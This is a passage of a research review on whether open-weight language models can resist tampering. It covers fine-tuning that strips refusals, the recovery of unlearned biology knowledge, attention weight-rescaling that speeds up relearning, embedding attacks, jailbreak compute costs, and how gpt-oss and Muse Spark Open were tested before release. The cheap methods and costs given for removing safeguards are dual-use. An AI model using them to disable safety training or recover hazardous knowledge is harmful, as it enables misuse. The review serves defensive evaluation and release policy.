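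Results also shifted when Qi and colleagues used a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, adjusted the training settings slightly, or changed the format of the test prompts. An attacker needs no ingenuity to make these changes. The researchers recommend that people who propose defences state exactly which attacks each defence should withstand, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools.

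Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, have since narrowed their claims. Qi and colleagues quote them as claiming that TAR resists 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but their revised paper claims only hundreds. In it they thank several of the critics for useful discussions and acknowledge that TAR is less reliable against methods such as LoRA and against learning rates outside the range used in training. They expect later work to fix such gaps by adding the missing attacks to training, and report that patching individual weaknesses worked. The evidence so far gives limited support to this expectation. Patching helps against attacks the defender has thought of, but an attacker can choose a different one after the model is released.

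Qi and colleagues accept that an imperfect defence may still raise an attacker's costs. Suppose a defence forced the attacker to run 500 steps of full fine-tuning on an eight-billion-parameter model, with 64 texts of 512 tokens in each step. That would take about 790,000 TFLOPs, or 11 GPU-hours and $22 at the earlier rates. This is over 100 times the cost of the 19-cent LoRA run, but it would deter few people who want a compliant model.

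Such a defence can at most make an attack take as much computation as pretraining a model, because an attacker who can pretrain one doesn't need someone else's. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers of that kind for this reason. Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens would take about 60,000 times as much computation as the 500-step attack. These results don't rule out a defence that gets closer to that limit.

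A model that resisted fine-tuning for longer would still be open to other attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of safeguards in three open-weight models, argues that people who run their own copy may not need to change the weights, since they can alter prompts or activations at much lower cost. Kuo and colleagues similarly argue from their tests of direction removal that defences that train a model to withhold harmful knowledge will remain open to simple attacks as long as the model retains that knowledge.

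## Does it help to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model?

Removing refusals gains an attacker little if the model doesn't know the answer. Developers can try to make a model ignorant of a dangerous subject through unlearning or data filtering. Unlearning trains a finished model further until it does badly on the subject. Data filtering removes the subject from the training text before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning reverses most unlearning within a few steps. Filtering lasts much longer in some tests, but reversing it still costs less than $100 at the model sizes studied so far. An attacker can also often supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

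### Unlearning after training

One widely used unlearning method, RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. With a for the activations of the model in training, a_old for those of the original and u for a fixed random vector, it minimises

‖a − cu‖² on text about the subject + λ‖a − a_old‖² on other text

where c and λ are constants. The first term pushes the activations towards noise, and the second keeps everything else in place. Neither term requires the model to erase what it has stored.

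Che and colleagues applied RMU and seven other methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 passages from biology papers as the material to forget. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote its questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The table gives the best version of each method, and the last column is a conversation score out of ten.

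| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
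| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

A developer who tested only with prompts would conclude that most of these methods work. Che and colleagues rate each one by

(fall in biology score − fall in utility) / (original biology score − 25%)

so 1 means that the model has dropped to guessing and lost nothing else. Circuit breakers did best, with (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96, yet tampering brought that model back to 66%.

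Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. With at most 16 steps and 128 examples, it recovered more than 30 percentage points against every method that had kept the model useful. A single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points against six of the eight methods. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, resisted best, but it left the model barely able to write fluent text, judging by its conversation score.

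A single training step can't teach a model much biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports more direct evidence from models that had unlearned both hazardous biology and hacking. Fine-tuning them on a few samples from one subject also restored the other. Biology texts don't teach hacking, so the fine-tuning must have removed something that was blocking both.

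### Embedding attacks as a test for hidden knowledge

An embedding attack doesn't change the weights, which makes it an attractive way to test whether a model has really forgotten something. In the Harry Potter experiment by Schwinn and colleagues, an embedding attack raised the unlearned model's score from 3.6% to 30.9%. But sampling 100 answers to each question without any attack raised it nearly as much, to 27.8%.

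The stronger evidence comes from vectors tested on new questions. Schwinn and colleagues fitted one set of vectors to a quarter of the questions and scored 28.6% on the other three quarters. The vectors can't have contained the answers to those other questions, because the optimiser never saw them. They found a similar effect when they taught a Llama-2 model invented facts and then made it unlearn them. Under attack, the model's score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from below 0.3 to about 0.5, including on questions held back from the fitting.

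Vectors fitted to a known answer are much weaker evidence. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one optimised vector could make a model output 150 random characters. No model has stored those characters, so the vector must carry them. It has ample room, since 150 random letters and digits contain about 900 bits, while 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each take up 65,536. The attack also produced the "forgotten" material from base, fine-tuned and unlearned models, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell them apart. An auditor therefore needs vectors that work on questions they weren't fitted to and, ideally, a comparison model that never learned the subject.

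### Filtering before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such comparison models. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some using ordinary data and others using data without hazardous biology.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches documents for terms on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the pretraining data.

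They also had to fix the test, because a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without any knowledge of biology by choosing the longest answer to every question. They kept 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without being shown the alternatives.

The filtered models scored about as low as guessing on the second test and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breakers.

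An attack on a filtered model can also mislead an auditor. O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the activations on 32 questions and applied them to new questions. This raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly far when the prompt listed the answer options, but not when the model rated each answer separately. They suspect the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. A rise in multiple-choice scores under attack is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

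These results come from base models that had not been trained for conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. The questions test factual recall, which is only part of what a weapons project would need.

### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

Later studies found that filtering works before an attack, but their results differ on how long it lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

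The advantage was smaller under attack. To bring the 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap between document filtering and RMU for biology in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. Reversing RMU took 13 million tokens, and reversing document filtering took 85 to 92 million.

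*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the weakest result for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. A model with about one billion parameters, trained on the rest, then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

They then added suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step in the wrong direction on some of the removed medical documents:

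θ ← θ + cη∇L

Here L is the loss on those documents, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength. Ordinary training would subtract the gradient. Suppression raised the required number of tokens to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, and barely changed the loss on general text. The advantage was a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters and grew with model size, though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model.

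Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and their standard safeguard is to filter viral data out of the pretraining data. In models of up to three billion parameters, filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data recovered almost all of the lost performance.

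The table compares these results by the computation used. The first three figures were calculated with the 6NL formula for full fine-tuning, and Maiwald and colleagues measured the last.

| Safeguard | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 620 |
| Filtering and suppression, medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 13,000 |
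| Filtering, hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | up to 305 million | up to 12.6 million |
| Filtering, viral proteins | 3 billion | not comparable | 14 to 24 million |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate a cost of $47 to $79 for their largest model, and about $50 for one fine-tuning run against O'Brien and colleagues' models. At the GPU speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own model, the first two attacks in the table would cost about 0.2 cents and 4 cents.

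The range is so wide partly because the studies used different tests of whether the filtered model had caught up. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can probably make much of that improvement by learning how such papers are written, without learning many facts. Their unfiltered model had also trained on relatively little text, so there was less medical knowledge to match. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to difficult questions, which is closer to what an attacker wants.

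The effect of model size is also unsettled. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens as a share of their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models, and suggest that the fine-tuning needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones.

### Is missing knowledge the reason for the resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the slow recovery of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* may have little to do with missing knowledge. Their argument uses a property of attention, the part of each layer that mixes information between tokens. It compares a query vector q with a key vector k, and only the product matters:

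(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α therefore leaves every output unchanged, but it changes how the model learns. Measured on the scale of the original weights, a step of plain gradient descent now moves the query weights 1/α² times as far and the key weights α² times as far, or 1/64 and 64 times as far at α = 8. An attacker can make the change in one pass over the weights, without data or training.

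Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the published models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, with three runs per setting:

| Model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. The results on new questions support a weaker conclusion, because rescaling cut the accuracy gap between the models from about 15 points to 6 without closing it. New questions are also a better measure of knowledge, since a model can memorise the questions it trains on. Three runs are too few to be sure of the remaining 6-point gap.

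The attack also used plain gradient descent, and the effect may differ with more common optimisers. Still, the slowed unfiltered model had seen all the biology and recovered more slowly than the filtered model, so slow recovery doesn't prove that knowledge is absent.

### Ways around a filter

The simplest way around a filter is to put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences still worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract.

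O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the text gains little from the model. This is reasonable if the person only needs to look up a fact, but less convincing if a capable model can explain a paper, combine it with others or find the mistake in a failed experiment.

The second route is further training, where the main obstacle may be data. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that a good dataset on a truly dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. But the $200,000 includes writing the test questions, and they fine-tuned on existing scientific papers. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant protein data is already public. An attacker may not even need the removed data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins,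 it regained 63% of its lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, though only 33% on a second test. Suitable data is therefore harder to get for knowledge that few people have written down than for knowledge in published papers.

### What a filter can't separate

Filtering suits narrow factual subjects better than general skills. Repairing software takes the same programming ability as attacking it, and removing all code from the training data would take away one of the main reasons people use the model.

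Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed cybersecurity knowledge from a model, but the data they removed were research papers, and ordinary code stayed in the training set. They also removed Lisp, a rare programming language, while keeping the common ones. These results suggest that a developer can remove a specialised part of programming, but they don't show that anyone can remove a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws while keeping it good at programming.

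Filtering out one subject can also weaken the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, even in biology and medicine. In a model with one billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter increased the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions. Labelling errors add to the damage by removing harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

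Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to jailbreak. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to comply. A filtered model without refusals may still attempt an answer and get it wrong. It can still be trained to refuse, at least after token filtering. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model struggled to tell medical questions from others.

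### Deciding before pretraining

A developer has to choose which subjects to filter out of the training data before the most expensive stage of training, and correcting an oversight means training the model again. Filtering can't help with a model that already exists.

Two related methods make the choice less rigid. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as covering that subject changes only the reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change mainly those weights, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. It slowed general learning by 6%, and reversing it took 92 million tokens of further training, as many as reversing the stricter filter.

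Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own removable module. One training run then produces versions with different abilities, whereas filtering the training data would need a separate run for each version. A developer could release the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model for approved users. In models of up to five billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. Removal also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but they allowed the attacker only about 0.5 million tokens per subject.

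For a model that has already been pretrained, Rathi and Radford point to a method from Lee and colleagues, who made a model unlearn a subject and then trained a new model from scratch to imitate it. The new model learns the behaviour without the knowledge still hidden in the first. The method requires a second training run, and O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 500 million parameters and against at most 500 steps of fine-tuning.

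## What should a developer test and decide before releasing weights?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that someone will remove its refusals, because no defence has reliably kept them in place against people who hold the weights. The most important test is therefore of what the model can do once it complies. The evidence on attacks suggests a plan with four steps:

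1. Remove the refusals with several families of attack, trying many settings for each.
2. Discard any attacked version that has lost much of its general ability.
3. Give the remaining versions the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser, and test them on dangerous tasks.
4. Report the success rate together with the cost of the attack and the ability that survived it, and compare the results with models that people can already use.

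### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI followed much of this plan before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The company accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues ran the tests, concentrating on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the researchers judged gpt-oss too far from a dangerous level of that ability for fine-tuning to matter.

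For biology, OpenAI combined anti-refusal training of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning on specialist questions, and let the model use a web browser. The fine-tuned model beat the estimated score of human experts on free-response questions about biological threats. The release version had scored zero on them because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others.

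OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach that level in biology or cybersecurity either.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, the two cheapest parts of the test. Developers who can't spend millions of dollars on specialist training may therefore still find much of the risk by doing only those two parts. However, this result comes from one model, which OpenAI had already trained extensively before the test began.

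The cybersecurity training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, no version succeeded on simulated computer networks. Gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early.

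Other people can partly compensate for those weaknesses after release, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their supporting software was simple, and that a system which tracks progress and divides up the work might have done better. Repeated attempts can also help. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

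### Enough attacks and enough settings

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with one method, but a developer whose first attack works less well can't conclude that the model is resistant. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of 21 models. A developer who tried only that attack would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

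The number of settings tried matters for the same reason. Suppose 5% of an attack's settings remove a model's refusals without damaging the model. Ten random trials would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding at least one of those settings, and 40 trials would have an 87% chance. The 40-trial searches by Hossain and colleagues should do better than random choice, because later trials draw on the results of earlier ones.

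A developer can't assume a larger model will be safer. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials of LoRA fine-tuning with 64 harmful examples on two larger models. Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. With jailbreak-tuning, the larger Qwen model scored 0.88 and the smaller one 0.89.

Developers also need more than one measure of harmfulness. Across attacked models, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with increases on three other safety tests, so a model that looks resistant on one test may look vulnerable on another.

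### Compute to 50% risk

A success rate doesn't show how much effort an attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose a measure borrowed from computer security, where analysts rate a lock or a cipher by the work needed to break it. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at the point where an attack has broken half of the requests:

C₅₀ = the smallest C(k) for which R(k) ≥ 50%

Here R(k) is the share of requests broken within k attempts, and C(k) is the average number of FLOPs spent per request over those attempts. The attacker stops working on a request once an attempt succeeds. Suppose there are four requests and each attempt uses 3 TFLOPs. One request is broken on the first attempt, one on the second, one on the fifth and one never. Half are therefore broken within two attempts per request. By that point the attacker has made 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 attempts in total, so C₅₀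 is 7 × 3 / 4 = 5.25 TFLOPs. If an attack doesn't break half of the requests within the allowed attempts, C₅₀ is infinite.

The table gives C₅₀ in TFLOPs for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Attack | 0.5B model | 7B model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

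Attackers can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the relevant figure for the 7B model is 22.8 TFLOPs, and the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. A developer who tested only with GCG would instead conclude that the larger model took 20 times as much compute to break.

A developer should also report results separately for each category of harm, because an average over all requests can hide a weak spot. In a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, C₅₀ for the templates varied about fivefold between categories. It was near the top of that range for harassment and near the bottom for cybercrime.

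Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't cover embedding attacks or fine-tuning, so their figures may overstate the computation needed to break a model whose weights are public. For example, the 330-TFLOP fine-tuning run estimated earlier adds only 3.3 TFLOPs per answer when spread over 100 requests.

### What a cheap tampering test can predict

When developers keep their weights private, the risk is instead that customers may find prompts the developers never thought of. Che and colleagues investigated whether tampering with a model could give advance warning of such prompts. They compare this to engineers testing a building under heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

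In tests of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the lost performance as the best of five prompt attacks in all but one version. A few steps of fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of how badly a model might behave under prompts. The estimate can be far too high, though, as it was for the circuit-breaker model, where tampering recovered much more than any prompt attack.

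Embedding attacks can help a developer rank versions of a model, because they tended to recover more from the versions that were also more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also used the results of other attacks to predict the worst result from prompt attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, so the variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%.

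The UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack as a harder test and kept its details from the researchers who prepared the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and the clearest ones came from fine-tuning on harmless text and deleting the model's least important weights. Embedding attacks are therefore a less reliable warning of unfamiliar attacks than the first result suggests.

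All 65 models came from one base model, and 64 of them were snapshots taken during training with eight methods. Snapshots from the same run resemble one another, so they provide weaker evidence than 65 independent models would. Success in recovering answers to one biology test also predicted little about results on the institute's separate biology evaluation. The nine models used to study refusals showed no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. The evidence better supports using fine-tuning as a cautious upper estimate than using embedding attacks as a predictor.

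### What Meta published in 2026

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, found "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and determined that the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

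In the announcement, Meta doesn't say whether its testers removed the refusals before measuring what the model could do. Without that information, readers can infer little from strong safeguards about the copies that attackers will make. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. Publishing the full evaluation after the weights also prevents outside experts from using it to influence the release decision.

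Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token. The LoRA run that took 6,700 TFLOPs on a 7B model would therefore take about 42,000 TFLOPs on this one, roughly six times as much. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the weights take up 816 GB even at one byte per parameter. Still, Meta reports that the model runs on two desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, so a well-funded individual could run an altered copy without an outside provider.

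Attackers may also need less expertise than Wallace and colleagues assumed when they imagined an adversary with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published on the day of the release, announces software for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on this model. Such software serves legitimate developers, but it also makes it easier for novices to do some of the work that once required a specialist. A realistic test should let the simulated attacker use whatever software will be public at release.

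### Open, delayed, partial or hosted

A developer can publish the weights immediately, publish them later, publish only some models or parts of a model, or offer access only through its own servers. Meta did several of these in 2026. It released the first Muse Spark in April without its weights. Version 1.2 was also closed at first, then became Muse Spark Open in October. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta had not decided whether to publish version 1.3. Meta also intends to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as reasons.

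Delaying the release of weights lets the developer watch how people misuse a hosted model before making an irreversible choice. The delay only helps if someone uses the time, for example to run tampering tests, give outside evaluators access or warn the makers of vulnerable software.

A developer can make a partial release by withholding its most capable model, as Meta does, or by publishing a model without the part that holds knowledge of a sensitive subject. The second approach protects only the knowledge in the withheld part, and so far researchers have tested it on small models.

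Customers who can only exchange text with a hosted model can't use embedding attacks or direction removal, though a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one, still lets them weaken refusals. Hosting doesn't prevent misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, mentions that someone had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons. But the developer of a closed model can at least discover such use and respond.

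### Hosting sites and the law

Sites that distribute weights can set conditions and remove files, but their control is limited. Meta published Muse Spark Open through four download services and seven companies that run it for customers. If one service removed the model, people could still get it from the others or from one another. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models labelled as lacking safeguards, which suggests that its rules have not kept such models off the site. A licence can restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker.

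The EU's AI Act treats the most capable open models much like closed ones. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation duties in Article 53, but, as Constantin explains, not if they are classified as carrying systemic risk. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find.

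A model that uses 42 billion parameters per token reaches 10^25 FLOPs of training computation at about 40 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate. Even below that level, a model with downloadable weights may not qualify for the exemption, which covers only genuinely open-source releases. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open sets limited commercial terms, which could disqualify the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

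The decision to release depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. A new release is less likely to give attackers a dangerous ability when the lag is long, while a short lag leaves defenders little time between the first closed model with such an ability and the first open one. Hossain and colleagues put the lag for leading open models at several months.

In the latest scores, the gap depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, with results for other leading models. The table gives the highest score in each group on six of Amazon's tests.

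| Test | Open models | Current closed models | Previous closed generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding agents | 63.3 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2, software | 31.5 | 69.9 | 31.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| Amazon's private long tasks | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

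The best open model beat the previous closed generation on all of these tests, though only narrowly on FrontierSWE. Open models were level with the best current closed models on the first two tests and far behind on the last three. The long tasks may be the most relevant to multi-step cyberattacks. None of the tests measures misuse directly, so a developer should measure the gap on the dangerous task itself.

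Comparisons between models also go out of date quickly. Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States. Less than seven weeks later, Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's private software tasks, compared with 28.1 for Muse Spark Open. A judgement that a new model adds little risk may therefore rest on an outdated baseline by the time people use the model.

### Weighing openness against withholding

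Amazon's customers want open weights because they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. A hospital or law firm could keep confidential records on its premises. Customers also don't depend on a provider that might change or withdraw the model.

Meta adds that open models help safety research advance. The research on refusals supports this, since almost all of it depends on public weights. Because independent researchers could attack the models themselves, they could show that circuit breakers and other defences were weaker than reported. Che and colleagues published 64 of their models so that others could continue the work.

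Withholding a model also achieves less when a similar one is already available. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. They had applied the harmful fine-tuning only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the other models. Developers in one country can't prevent releases in another, and researchers cited by CBS News think that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States.

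The argument for withholding weights is that a release is permanent and others can remove its safeguards for little money. A developer who publishes a model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to everyone, including people who would fail a provider's checks. Benefits such as privacy and customisation don't always require the newest model, so delaying a release may preserve much of their value.

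Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness in the argument that a release adds little. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and the best open model scores 50. If each new release adds three points, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the fourth release scores 62. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

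An absolute limit would have prevented the fourth release in this example, but only if every capable developer observed one. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. They therefore call for better protection against fine-tuning and for investment in society's defences against biological and other threats, which would still help after someone had published a dangerous model.
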